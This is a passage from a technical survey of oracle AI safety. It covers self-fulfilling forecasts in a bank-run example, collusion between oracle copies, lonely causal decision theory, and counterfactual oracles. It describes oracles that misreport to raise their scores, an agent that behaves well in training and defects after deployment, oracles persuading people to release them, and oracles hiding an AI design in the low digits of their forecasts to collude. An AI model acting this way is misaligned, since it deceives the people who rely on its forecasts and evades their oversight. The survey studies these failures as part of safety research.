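An oracle that counts only causal influence follows CDT, and one that counts both kinds behaves as EDT or FDT recommends. None of the standard theories counts only acausal influence. An oracle might do so if it believed that its copy's forecast would be published but its own would not. In the example here, such an oracle gives the same report as the causal oracle because each copy has half the readers.

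These oracles misreport because they have a stake in whether a run happens. An oracle that reports 0.25 has a Brier loss of 0.5625 if a run happens and 0.0625 if it doesn't, so it gains from anything that makes a run less likely. Treutlein and Hudson compare such a forecaster to a trader who already owns securities that pay out if some event happens. The trader may buy more of them at a loss if the purchase makes the event more likely and so raises the value of the rest. A forecaster that reports one half loses the same amount either way, so it has no such stake, and the formula gives an error of zero. In the version of the bank run with a base rate of 0.4, the reports are above one half and the oracle gains from making a run more likely, so an oracle that counts one channel reports 0.75 when the true risk is 0.7.

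The two copies are also in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each can report either 0 or 0.25. These are the first copy's expected losses:

| | Copy reports 0 | Copy reports 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Report 0 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| Report 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.2125 |

If the first copy treats the other's report as fixed, reporting 0.25 is better in both columns. Two causal oracles therefore end up with 0.2125 each, although both would do better if they both reported 0. Oracles that also count acausal influence both report 0. This cooperation benefits the copies but harms anyone who wanted an accurate forecast.

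The size of the error depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a report of 0 receives an infinite penalty if a run follows. Treutlein and Hudson find that the largest possible error under this score, for a given slope, is a little under half that under the Brier score. In the bank run, an oracle that counts both channels would report about 18% under the logarithmic score, and the true risk would be 27%. An oracle that counts one channel would report 27%, and the true risk would be 31%.

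### Maximising a score or reporting an estimate

These solutions assume that the oracle chooses the report with the best expected score. Rubi and Johannes point out that a policy of estimating the probabilities and reporting them truthfully would do equally well on historical data. The two policies differ only when a forecast can affect the outcome.

In their example, a forecast of 80% for A and 20% for B would be accurate once published, and so would a forecast of 30% for A and 70% for B. An oracle that maximises its expected score chooses 80/20, because the result is then easier to predict. Under the Brier score for A, the expected loss is 0.16 for the 80/20 forecast and 0.21 for the 30/70 forecast. A truthful oracle has no preference between the two, so something else must determine which one it publishes.

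Details of the scoring rule that make no difference to a truthful oracle can also change what a score-maximising oracle reports. Suppose the developers add a bonus of 1 point whenever A does not happen. If forecasts can't influence A, the bonus doesn't change which report is best, so the rule is still strictly proper. But if they can, the expected score is 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04 at the first fixed point and 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49 at the second, so the oracle now chooses 30/70. Treutlein and Hudson prove that for either outcome of a yes-or-no question, some strictly proper rule rewards fixed points that make that outcome more likely. With symmetric rules, such as the Brier and logarithmic scores, the oracle always prefers the fixed point furthest from one half.

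In the two-by-two table, counting influence leads to false reports only if the oracle also uses that influence to improve its score. A truthful oracle may know exactly how its readers and its copy's readers will react and still report 1/3 in the bank run, because 1/3 is the only forecast it would believe after publishing it.

Rubi and Johannes argue that training may produce truthful oracles because truthfulness is the simpler policy. A truthful oracle only has to estimate the probabilities, while one that maximises its score must also work out which report would score best. This extra calculation never changes the answer on historical data. They offer no experiment to support the argument, and it may not hold if developers also select models on their live results. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* gives the example of a search that keeps the learning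 methods with the best total score. If the forecasts affect the outcomes, such a search favours methods that exploit this influence.

One could instead look for a scoring rule under which truthful reporting scores best. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes-or-no events, a suitable rule can bring the best-scoring report as close to the truth as one likes if there is a known limit on how strongly the world reacts to the report. Under the rules they use, the penalty for a small mistake grows exponentially with the reported probability. To keep the error in the bank run example to one percentage point, the rule would have to penalize a small mistake near 2/3 almost 800 times as heavily as the same mistake near 1/2. They prove that every rule that can bring the best-scoring report this close to the truth has similarly uneven penalties, and that with three or more outcomes no proper rule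 can make the error arbitrarily small.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the model. An audit can reveal whether an expert misreported, as when an investigator subpoenas the documents behind a financial institution's figures. Chan finds that strictly proper scoring rules fail to deter manipulation, but a simple class of other rules discourages it.

### How many forecasts a blind oracle can give

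Rubi and Johannes argue that blindness solves the problem of choosing among several accurate forecasts. If the oracle treats the rest of the world as constant, only one forecast is valid. This is true for any given f. But in the bank run, f depends on what forecasts the depositors read, so the oracle needs some belief about those forecasts.

Later in the post, Rubi and Johannes describe how this could go wrong. Suppose a blind oracle has an accurate model of the computer system it runs on but doesn't recognise that system as itself. To forecast the run, it has to predict what that system will publish, which depends on what the system predicts about another copy, and so on. If the oracle solves this recursion, it reaches a fixed point.

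In the bank run, only one forecast is accurate once published. An oracle that starts by assuming a published forecast of 0 gets a risk of 0.2. Assuming 0.2 gives 0.28, then 0.312, and the numbers approach 1/3. But in the newspaper example from Oesterheld and colleagues, where forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate, the same process leads to 0.1 from any starting point below 0.6 and to 0.9 from any above it. An arbitrary first guess could therefore lead a blind oracle to announce that a run is nearly certain, and readers would make the forecast come true. Rubi and Johannes think this may still be less dangerous than an oracle that selects a fixed point to serve some objective.

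Treutlein and Hudson describe a similar process as a game between two parts of an oracle. One part chooses the forecast that scores best given the oracle's current belief, and the other updates the belief to account for the forecast. The game is in equilibrium exactly when the forecast is a fixed point. Such an oracle reports its true beliefs and does not choose among fixed points to raise its score, but there may still be several it could settle on.

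The recursion stops if the oracle replaces every reference to its own forecasts with a fixed assumption, such as the output of some simpler system. Rubi and Johannes suggest this as a way to get a single answer, but the answer's accuracy depends on the assumption. If the oracle assumes that the published forecasts will be 0.5, it calculates a risk of 0.4. Both copies publish 0.4, and the true risk is then 0.36. If it assumes 0, it reports 0.2 and the true risk is 0.28. A blind oracle reports 1/3 in the bank run only if it correctly anticipates what the depositors will read.

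A commenter on Rubi and Johannes's post objects to designs that impair an AI system's thinking, calling them unnatural and likely to break. The commenter would rather give the system an unusual goal. The objection applies most clearly to an oracle that must not find out that it exists. The two-part oracle needs no false beliefs, because the part that forms beliefs fully accounts for the forecast's effects.

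### Whether the two channels are exhaustive

Because the two channels are exhaustive by definition, Rubi and Johannes conclude that an oracle whose decision theory includes neither must be consequence-blind. But an oracle's decision theory can include only part of a channel. The oracle might consider how journalists will react to a forecast but not how depositors will, or recognise an exact copy of itself but not a slightly older version. In the bank run, s could then have any value from 0 to 0.4, and the report could be anything from 1/3 down to 0.

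A system's training can also favour influence that the system never considers. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS* describes a test in which a system plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past and future selves. Cooperating lowers its reward now and raises it at the next step, so a consequence-blind system should defect. Some systems trained with a form of Q-learning (a method that estimates the value of each action from experience) can still fail the test, even when they are trained only on their immediate reward. Systems trained by supervised learning can also fail if a second learning process adjusts the supervised one.

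An oracle's goals matter as well. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that consequence-blindness only stops a model from seeking influence as a means to something else. The model could still value influence for its own sake. If it predicts what a power-seeking person would say, it will produce words meant to gain power for that person. Rubi and Johannes acknowledge that whether an oracle is consequence-blind depends on its beliefs and objectives as well as its decision theory, and that these are hard to separate.

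### Whether acausal oracles are more dangerous

Rubi and Johannes consider acausal oracles more dangerous than causal ones because an oracle that also counts the evidence its choice provides has more to optimise over. They expect causal oracles to make overt self-fulfilling prophecies at critical moments, and acausal oracles to manipulate people more subtly over long periods by cooperating with past and future copies of themselves. This cooperation could undo the benefit of making an oracle care only about its current forecast. These are conjectures, and the post reports no experiments on them.

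The acausal oracle takes every dependence into account, including causal ones, so it belongs in the bottom right cell of the two-by-two table. Its error is 20 points, compared with 5 for the causal oracle, and the gap grows with the number of copies. Suppose four copies publish forecasts, each with a quarter of the readers. Each copy's forecast then affects the risk with a slope of only 0.1, and a causal oracle reports 30% when the true risk is 32%. With a hundred copies, its report is within a tenth of a percentage point of the truth. The acausal oracle reports 0% in every case, and the true risk is 20%. If many people consult separate copies of one model, almost all of the model's influence is acausal for any single copy. With only one copy, there is no acausal influence, and the two oracles give the same report.

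A larger error is not always more harmful, since the false report of 0 makes a run less likely. The acausal oracle can also be the more accurate of the two. Suppose each copy forecasts a run on a different bank, and depositors who read that one bank is in danger move their money to the other. The risk to the first bank is then

f = 0.4 + 0.2p − 0.2q

and the risk to the second is the same with p and q exchanged. A causal oracle counts a slope of 0.2 and reports 0.375. An oracle that counts only acausal influence has a slope of −0.2 and reports about 0.417. For an oracle that counts both, the two effects cancel, and it reports 0.4, which is the true risk to each bank.

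## Lonely causal decision theory

Lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) is a variant of CDT in which the agent assumes that its action cannot affect any other agent's decisions or its own later ones. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Shimi and Hubinger, 2021) proposed it to stop AI systems from deceiving people. Shimi and Hubinger could not define deception precisely enough to forbid it, so they looked for a broader property that would rule it out along with some harmless behaviour. An agent that assumes its actions cannot affect people's decisions has no reason to mislead them.

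### The algorithm

An LCDT agent needs a causal graph in which some variables carry the label "decision". These include choices by people and by other AI systems, as well as the agent's own later choices. The agent then selects an action in four steps:

1. Find every path of arrows from the current decision to another decision.
2. Delete the last arrow on each path, which is the one pointing into the other decision.
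3. Fill the gap with a prior, a fixed set of probabilities for the agent's own action, and average the other decision over it.
4. Choose the action with the highest expected utility in the altered graph, as CDT would.

In the third step, let H be another person's decision, a any action the agent might take, and π(a) the prior probability of that action. The agent replaces P(H | do(a)) with

P(H) = Σ π(a) P(H | do(a)),

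where the sum runs over all the actions. Suppose you take an umbrella 90% of the time if the agent predicts rain and 10% of the time if it doesn't. With a prior of one half for each prediction, the agent assumes a 50% chance that you will take the umbrella, whatever it predicts.

The agent makes these cuts only when it makes a decision. The rest of the time, it can learn and keep an accurate model of the world, including how people react to what it does.

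### The test problems

Shimi and Hubinger compare CDT and LCDT on a set of small decision problems. They use some to check whether an LCDT agent can still do useful work. Others reward deception, and on those they want the LCDT agent to do worse than a CDT agent.

In the simplest problem, the agent earns 1 point for choosing the same action as a person, who chooses A with probability ¼ and B with probability ¾. The agent's choice doesn't affect the person's, so LCDT has no arrow to delete and, like CDT, recommends B.

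In iterated imitation, the agent imitates a person over several rounds and knows in advance what the person will do in every round but the last. If the agent has failed in all the earlier rounds, the person copies its final action, which guarantees a match. Otherwise the person chooses at random. Suppose there are three rounds, with 1 point for each early match and 10 for the last. An agent that matches twice expects 2 + 5 = 7 points, while one that fails twice on purpose gets 10, so CDT and EDT both recommend failing. An LCDT agent deletes the arrows from its own choices to the person's last choice, so it expects a deliberate failure to lose a point and gain nothing. It therefore matches the person in both early rounds.

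The approval problem has two versions. In one, a formula compares the agent's action with the desired action and awards the point directly, and CDT and LCDT both recommend the desired action. In the other, a person sees the action and awards the point. CDT still recommends the desired action, but an LCDT agent deletes the arrow from its action to the person and becomes indifferent between the actions, even if it knows which one the person would approve of.

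In a variant of several problems, the agent can first rewrite the algorithm it will use later. A CDT agent usually has no reason to do so, because its later self will already make the best choice by CDT's standards. The exception involves HCH, a hypothetical procedure in which a person answers questions with the help of simulated people, who can consult further simulated people. The agent has to give the answer that HCH would give, but a CDT agent will first tamper with its own internal model of HCH, for example by making the simulated people always give the same answer, since that is easier to predict. An LCDT agent sees no benefit in any self-modification, because it deletes every arrow from its choice about self-modification to later decisions. Shimi and Hubinger assume that an indifferent agent will do whatever takes the least effort, so it will not modify itself.

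The last problem represents an AI system that behaves well in training so that it can misbehave after release. The agent goes through some training steps and then some deployment steps, without knowing which step it is at. At each step it can defect, which ends the game, or cooperate, after which it moves to the next step and forgets where it was. Defecting is worth 1 in training, where the action passes through an overseer, and 4 in deployment. An agent that cooperates at every step gets 0.

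Theorists find it hard to say what CDT recommends here. With one step of each kind, an agent that defects with probability x at each step expects

x + 4x(1 − x) = 5x − 4x²,

which is highest at x = 5/8. Shimi and Hubinger give one third as the usual answer, but that figure belongs to the puzzle they adapted, the absent-minded driver, which has different payoffs. With either figure, the agent sometimes cooperates in training and defects after release. An LCDT agent deletes the arrow to the overseer, so it assumes that its action makes no difference in training. Only the deployment steps then affect its choice, and it always defects. Its developers can therefore see it defect in training and correct it before release, which is what Shimi and Hubinger want.

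They also tried several variants and rejected them:

- LCDT[N] deletes an arrow only after the path has passed through N other decisions. With N = 1, the agent already fails on purpose in iterated imitation.
- Symmetric CDT also deletes the arrows between other agents' decisions. The agent then cannot model people who influence one another, so it cannot predict HCH.
- Nash LCDT makes the same cuts as LCDT but assumes that the other agents will do whatever is worst for the agent. This leaves it indifferent in several of the problems.
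- Nash CDT makes the same pessimistic assumption without the cuts, so the agent expects others to watch what it does and then work against it.

### The bank run under LCDT

In Shimi and Hubinger's problems, the prior over the agent's action never changes what an LCDT agent does. The prior can matter only if the agent affects some later variable along a path without other agents, and another agent downstream also affects that variable. Public forecasts meet both conditions because a forecast affects its score directly, and its readers also affect the score by changing the outcome.

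In the bank run, the risk is f = 0.2 + 0.2p + 0.2q, where p and q are the two copies' forecasts. Withdrawing money is a decision, so the first copy deletes the arrow from p to its readers. It then assumes that they react to a forecast of m, the mean of its prior over its own report. It treats the other copy's forecast as given, as CDT would. It therefore calculates a risk of

0.2 + 0.2m + 0.2q.

This number doesn't depend on p, so the first copy gets the best expected score by reporting it honestly. The second copy does the same. If each correctly predicts the other's forecast, then p = q and

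p = 0.25 + 0.25m.

| Prior mean m | Report | True probability of a run | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 | −5 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.35 | +2.5 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | +10 |

With a prior mean of 0.5, both copies report 0.375 and the true probability is 0.35. The forecast is accurate only if the prior mean is 1/3, which is also the fixed point. With a prior mean of 0, both copies report 0.25, as causal oracles would, but they report it honestly because 0.25 is the risk they calculate.

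The prior could come from experience. If each copy uses its previous report as the new prior mean, a starting value of 0.5 leads to reports of 0.375, 0.344 and 0.336, and the error shrinks by three quarters each time. If several forecasts would be accurate, the starting value can again determine which one the copies approach.

### Whether LCDT amounts to consequence-blindness

Rubi and Johannes equate LCDT with consequence-blindness because the causal part of the theory makes an oracle ignore acausal influence and the lonely part makes it ignore its influence on other agents. They call these agents "necessary intermediaries for a prediction to influence the world".

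An automatic trading rule is a counterexample. Suppose all the depositors in the bank run have handed their accounts to a program that withdraws money in proportion to the forecast. No one's decision comes between the forecast and the run, so an LCDT forecaster has no arrow to delete and knowingly misreports, exactly as a causal oracle does. If the program manages only half of each copy's share of the deposits, and the prior mean matches the actual report, the forecaster reports 0.30 and the true risk is 0.32. Rubi and Johannes mention the 2010 flash crash, a sudden fall in US share prices that involved automated trading, as an example of self-fulfilling predictions.

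A person wrote the trading program, but they made their decision before the forecast came out, so the forecast affects what the program does and not what its author chose. Labelling the program itself as an agent does make the forecaster ignore the program's reaction to the forecast. But the equivalence would hold in general only if the label covered everything that reacts to a forecast, whether or not it makes decisions in any ordinary sense.

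Simulations can also get around the cuts. In the comments on the post, a reader imagines someone running a thousand simulated copies of an LCDT agent and rewarding each copy for taking a particular action. If the agent thinks it is probably one of those copies, it has a reason to take that action. A simple program can check the action and deliver the reward, so no other agent's decision comes between the action and the reward.

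### Labelling the agents

LCDT's protection against deception depends on which parts of the agent's model are labeled as agents. If the model describes a person only as a physical mechanism, with no part labeled as an agent, LCDT permits every deception that CDT does. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge this and suggest two remedies, neither of which they tested. A language model may form the concept of an agent without special training, because it has to reproduce so much text about agents. Or developers could train the system to label things as people do, since people tend to see agents even where there are none.

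Labelling too many things is safer than labelling too few, although each extra label adds a reaction that the agent has to fill in from its prior. Koen Holtman, who works on the design of safe AI agents, argues in a comment that even imperfect labels would suppress some forms of manipulation. He also points out that a learned model may represent people and objects in a single variable, which developers would have to split before they could label the people.

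Even with correct labels, the agent can change what a decision leads to. In a commenter's example, a person is about to press one of two buttons, and the agent secretly swaps the wires. This changes what happens next but not which button the person presses. One author replies that developers would notice the rewiring in training, because the agent assumes that nothing it does will change how people react and so would have no reason to hide it. The commenter agrees that this works in many cases, but expects that developers who correct the tricks they notice will eventually be left with the ones they don't.

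### Planning with an inconsistent model

Joe Collman objects that an LCDT agent has to plan with a model that contradicts itself. Suppose you are flying a kite, and the agent considers burning it. Your next move is a decision, so the agent must assume that burning the kite won't affect what you decide. The agent can then be 99% certain that the kite no longer exists and 80% certain that you are still flying it.

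Holtman replies that the agent can still calculate a score for every action from an altered causal graph. In the world the agent considers, you would keep making the movements of flying a kite while holding a rope attached to nothing. He accepts that scores based on such strange situations could lead to poor or even dangerous choices, but he thinks the right inaccuracies can remove dangerous incentives and leave an agent fairly good at its job.

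Hubinger accepts the inconsistency. The agent knows that the deleted connections exist but ignores them when it chooses, and its learning is separate and unaffected. It also wouldn't want to stop using LCDT, because under LCDT it has no reason to think that modifying itself would achieve anything.

Collman's worry applies to almost everything the agent might do, since nearly any action with consequences changes someone's later options. An agent that ignores its effects on people may also harm them for a tiny gain. It might delete itself to free up disk space, because it assumes its future self will produce the same output regardless. Hubinger answers that the agent would also do this in training, where developers could correct it. LCDT is meant to produce an agent that never deceives its developers, and getting that agent to behave well is a separate task.

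The bank run contains a mild version of this inconsistency. Each copy knows it is about to publish 0.375 but assumes its readers will react to 0.5, which leads to an error of 2.5 percentage points.

### Useful work without influencing people

An LCDT agent cannot ask someone to open a door, because it assumes asking will make no difference. More generally, Holtman notes that if a person provides the agent's reward, every course of action looks equally good to the agent. If the reward came from a sensor instead, the agent could still do well and would have less incentive to manipulate bystanders.

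Shimi and Hubinger accept the limitation and propose using LCDT agents as simulators. For example, an agent could imitate HCH and get utility based on how closely its answer matches HCH's. This utility depends directly on the agent's own output, so the agent doesn't have to influence anyone. Similarly, a forecaster can improve its score by changing its forecast, without persuading anybody.

A good simulation of people may contain parts that count as agents. Collman points out that the agent running it would then assume that it could not affect the result through those parts, and would misjudge how changes to the simulation affect its answer. Hubinger calls this a real concern. He suggests that the agent would look for ways to simulate people without creating agents, which might be safer, but concedes that doing this efficiently may be impossible.

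### Long-term plans that bypass other agents

An LCDT agent can still plan far ahead. It ignores only consequences that run through other agents' decisions or its own later ones. In Shimi and Hubinger's example, the agent can take the first step towards building a paperclip factory, expecting that its future self will probably continue. It assumes it can't influence what its future self decides, but it can make the work easier by preparing the site. In iterated imitation, by contrast, the benefit of failing early depends entirely on another person's reaction.

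Such a plan requires a prior that makes the agent confident it will continue. A commenter suggests a prior under which the agent expects to do nothing after the current step, which would remove the incentive to start. But that agent would also see no point in gathering information or reasoning in stages. If it instead expected to keep deciding much as it does now, it could do both, but long-term plans would become possible again. One of the authors agrees that this is a problem for agents that solve tasks directly, and again recommends using LCDT for simulation.

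### Related designs and a trained relative

Holtman compares LCDT to work on causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that also mark an agent's decisions and goals. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses these diagrams to work out which variables an agent could have an incentive to observe or control. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable as a means to its goal only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that variable, to its utility. An LCDT agent deletes the last arrow into every other decision, so no such path runs through any of those decisions.

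Holtman also sees LCDT as an instance of counterfactual planning, his term for designs in which an agent finds the best action in a deliberately inaccurate model and then takes that action in the real world. His own designs usually change the model by giving the computer that runs the agent different software and leaving the rest of the world as it is, which he considers more coherent than LCDT's cuts. He also notes that LCDT's definition doesn't settle whether the prior may depend on earlier events. Developers could use that freedom to trade some protection against manipulation for better performance. In the bank run, a prior based on past reports makes the forecasts more accurate.

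No one appears to have trained an agent under the name LCDT, but Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, formalised and trained something close to it. Their agents ignore any effect that runs through "delicate" parts of the environment, meaning those that are easy to manipulate and hard to specify a reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. The agents do this by assuming that the delicate parts develop as they would have under some default action. The designers decide what counts as delicate, so they face a labelling problem too. The method generalises a 2016 proposal by Jessica Taylor for agents that ignore their effects through a chosen channel.

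In the first experiment, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points and the long path 1 point, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent trained with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still in the way, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, this second agent takes the short path.

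The second experiment simulates a system that recommends articles to ten types of user, who become more interested in whatever topics they see. An ordinary recommender gradually makes its users' tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues tried three ways of filling in the users' preferences: from a simulation with random recommendations, from a simple rule for how tastes change, and from the users' original tastes. All three reduced the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time.

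To use a method like this, designers need to know how people would have behaved if the agent had acted differently. Farquhar and colleagues note that beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot identify an effect along selected paths, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. The same difficulty would arise for an LCDT forecaster that publishes repeatedly if its readers' current reactions depended on its earlier forecasts.

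An agent can also influence people without having an incentive to do so. Even random recommendations changed the simulated users' tastes somewhat, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method makes an agent safe only where unintended side effects are unlikely to be harmful. In the bank run, two LCDT forecasters that report 0.375 have no incentive to cause a run, but they still raise its probability to 35%, from the 20% it would be if both reported 0.

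## Counterfactual oracles and answers nobody saw

An LCDT forecaster ignores its readers because its decision procedure leaves them out, while a counterfactual oracle ignores them because its reward depends only on answers that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed the counterfactual oracle for systems that might be clever enough to persuade people to release them from confinement. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it, and release brings the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle gives the answer that gets it released. If its developers always switched it off before anyone read the answer, it would have no reason to manipulate people, but it would also have no reason to give useful answers.

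### The reward

Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to withhold a small, random share of the oracle's answers. Nobody ever reads these answers. Instead, an automated system waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases, the oracle gets a reward of 0, and the developers switch it off before anyone reads its answer.

Let F be the quantity to forecast, o the oracle's answer, and S a proper scoring rule for which higher is better. Let W be the event that the answer is withheld, and let I be 1 if W happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

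R = I × S(F, o).

If W has probability ε, the expected reward is

ε × E[S(F, o) | W].

The factor ε is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which one is best. When W happens, nobody reads o, so F cannot depend on it:

E[F | W, o] = E[F | W].

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty under this condition, so the best answer is o = E[F | W], an honest forecast for the case in which nobody sees the answer. The persuasive answer no longer helps the oracle. If people read it, the oracle gets 0 whether or not they release it, and if they don't, the answer scores badly as a forecast.

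*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents a counterfactual oracle using two versions of the world, the actual one, in which people read the answer, and a counterfactual one, in which they don't. The diagram has an arrow from the answer to the actual world but none from the actual world to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world.

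Armstrong and O'Rourke also trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the forecasts stay hidden, the companies earn 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If a forecast is public, the company earns 70% of its original figure plus 60% of the forecast. They trained the network only on hidden forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero, but its error on public forecasts did not. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw the forecast, the network learns to forecast 6. If that forecast is made public, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, whereas a public forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

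People who ask about future risks may want a forecast of what would happen without that forecast. A counterfactual oracle can describe the disaster that would follow if nobody heard the warning.

### Training on a random sample

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a closely related training method in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. After the system has responded to its cases, developers choose a random subset to label and train on. Wei Dai's 2019 post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* argues that a counterfactual oracle is the same idea applied to forecasting. As long as the system can't predict which answers will be used for training, it can't behave well only on those.

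Historical data doesn't provide the same training. Rubi and Johannes point out that the withheld answers would normally have influenced the world, so the oracle learns to forecast as though its answer will stay hidden even when that is unlikely. Training is slow because the oracle learns nothing from the outcomes of the answers people see, and people can't use the answers that are withheld.

The method also requires an outcome to grade. An oracle can usefully forecast whether a medical treatment will work only if people test the treatment when they don't see the answer. In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask an oracle. His announcement, *Contest*, gives the example of choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. The funders commit to picking two teams at random if the answer is withheld, and to comparing them after a year. They then ask the oracle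 which team would most consistently beat its rival. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best suggestions for counterfactual oracles had them predict what people would have achieved by doing some difficult work themselves. One entry by Wei Dai, who won the prize for counterfactual oracles, was to have the oracle predict the most popular future posts on the Alignment Forum.

### The bank run with withheld forecasts

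In the bank run, the two copies' forecasts p and q give a risk of 0.2 + 0.2p + 0.2q. Suppose that depositors who don't get their usual forecast act as if it had been 25%. If each copy considers only its own forecast withheld, and treats the other's as given, the first copy calculates a risk of

0.2 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.2q = 0.25 + 0.2q.

The second copy does the same, so p = q = 0.25/0.8 = 0.3125. If the developers instead withhold both forecasts together and grade the copies only when they do so, the risk is 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.30, and both copies report that.

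The difference of 1.25 percentage points comes from the other copy, because withholding one forecast doesn't stop half the depositors from reading an identical one. The difference grows with the number of copies. If four copies share the readers equally and each predicts what would happen if only its own forecast were withheld, they report 0.321. A hundred copies report 0.333, almost exactly the fixed point of 1/3.

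In this example the leak makes the public forecast slightly more accurate. Once both copies publish 0.3125, the true risk is 0.325, while a report of 0.30 leads to a risk of 0.32. But the leak can be dangerous if several forecasts would be accurate once published, as with 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 in the newspaper example. A lone counterfactual oracle still has only one right answer, but a large group of oracles that read each other's forecasts could settle on 0.9 and cause the run.

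### Leaks through other oracles

People who badly want an answer may ask again if it is withheld. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. If an oracle predicts that people will ask a second oracle the same question and read the reply, its best forecast is for a world in which they have read that reply. Developers can safely ask several questions at once if a single random draw determines whether the answers are all withheld or all shown. Rubi and Johannes expect that operators would be tempted to repeat questions, perhaps by rewording them or breaking them into parts.

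The same leak can occur between companies. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will see its forecast but that people will see its rival's, so each revises its forecast in response to the other's until the two forecasts reach a fixed point. One commenter on Wei Dai's post notes that the companies would have to coordinate on the same random draw to avoid this. Otherwise the oracles learn from outcomes that their competitors' forecasts have influenced.

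Such a loop could be harmful even if neither oracle is trying to achieve anything. Suppose one oracle forecasts stock prices and another forecasts crop yields, and each simulates a world without itself. A commenter on Armstrong's 2019 post *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* imagines that both forecasts contain the code of the same hostile AI. In the crop oracle's simulation, people read the stock forecast, the AI escapes and takes control of farming, and it produces the yields that spell out its code. The stock oracle's simulation works the same way. Each forecast is then correct for a world without the oracle that made it. The example shows that such a fixed point can exist, but not that two real oracles would be likely to reach it.

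Armstrong's post describes oracles that cooperate on purpose. Each uses the least significant digits of its forecast, which barely affect accuracy, to hide the design of an AI that would give the other oracle the maximum reward. If the developers withhold each answer independently 1% of the time, people read the other oracle's answer in 99% of the cases where one is withheld. So each oracle can influence the cases that determine the other's reward. An oracle that counts only causal influence gains nothing by helping the other, but one that also counts acausal influence may reason that if it includes the design, a similar oracle will too. Armstrong adds that whether this happens depends on the oracles' decision theories, their incentives and the precautions people take.

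Making one oracle follow CDT may not be enough. If it can read the other oracle's code and sees that the other will include the design regardless, it may expect the resulting AI to reward it for including it too, which gives it an ordinary causal reason to do so.

The bank run contains a milder form of cooperation. Suppose each copy assumes that only its own forecast is withheld but recognises that the other's will match it. Its expected Brier loss is then

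0.25 − 0.3p + 0.6p²,

which is lowest at p = 0.25, although the risk in the graded case is 0.30. Withholding both forecasts together removes this incentive, because then neither forecast affects the risk.

| What each copy assumes | Report | Risk when graded | Risk when both are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own forecast is withheld; the other is fixed | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 0.325 |
| Only its own forecast is withheld; the other matches it | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
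| Both forecasts are withheld | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests that each oracle could suppose that its algorithm outputs nothing wherever anyone runs it. In the bank run, each copy would then assume that both forecasts are missing and report 0.30, without any coordination between the developers. Another commenter objects that supposing one oracle outputs nothing doesn't imply that the other outputs nothing, unless somebody has modelled their relationship. The reply is that the oracle could search its simulation for every process with the same logical structure as itself and delete their outputs. Nobody has a precise test for identifying those processes.

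Information can also leak backwards in time. In the *Contest* comments, one entrant proposes asking an oracle what message you would send to your past self a week from now if the oracle stayed silent. You could then relay messages from further ahead by including next week's answer in this week's. The entrant also warns that if the silence eventually leads to a hostile AI, that AI could write the messages. Wei Dai replies that the AI would have to be willing to sacrifice something in its own world to gain power in a different one, where people did see the answer. CDT would not recommend that. The commenters' partial remedy is to stop using week-long oracles for a week whenever one of their answers is withheld. This breaks the relay, though an AI that arises within the week could still send a message back.

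### Worlds with no predictor, or a simple one

An oracle could instead forecast a world in which it doesn't exist. Rubi and Johannes object that people in that world would still want an answer and might build another oracle to get it. That oracle would also forecast a world without itself, and so on, and the chain of forecasts could again end at a fixed point.

To prevent this, the imagined world has to be one where nobody can build an oracle. Such a world is very different from ours. People there might do useful research on AI safety, but their policies would be little help in deciding how to delay the release of advanced AI. It is also unclear what to exclude, since trading programs and even human forecasters can make self-fulfilling predictions. Developers also can't train an oracle for this task in the way Armstrong and O'Rourke propose, because they can't arrange for a random share of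 questions to play out in a world without oracles.

The imagined world could instead contain a simple predictor with fixed probabilities, much like the fixed assumption that stops a blind oracle's recursion. People in that world would then have a forecast and less reason to look for another. If the simple predictor always says 30% in the bank run, both copies report 0.32, and the true risk after publication is 0.328. The error is 0.8 percentage points, compared with 2 points when both forecasts are withheld, because the simple forecast is closer to what the depositors will read. Developers could train for this by publishing the simple forecast on the randomly chosen occasions. They would have to choose the simple predictor themselves, since an oracle that could influence the choice could use it to steer the outcome.

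### Asking a language model

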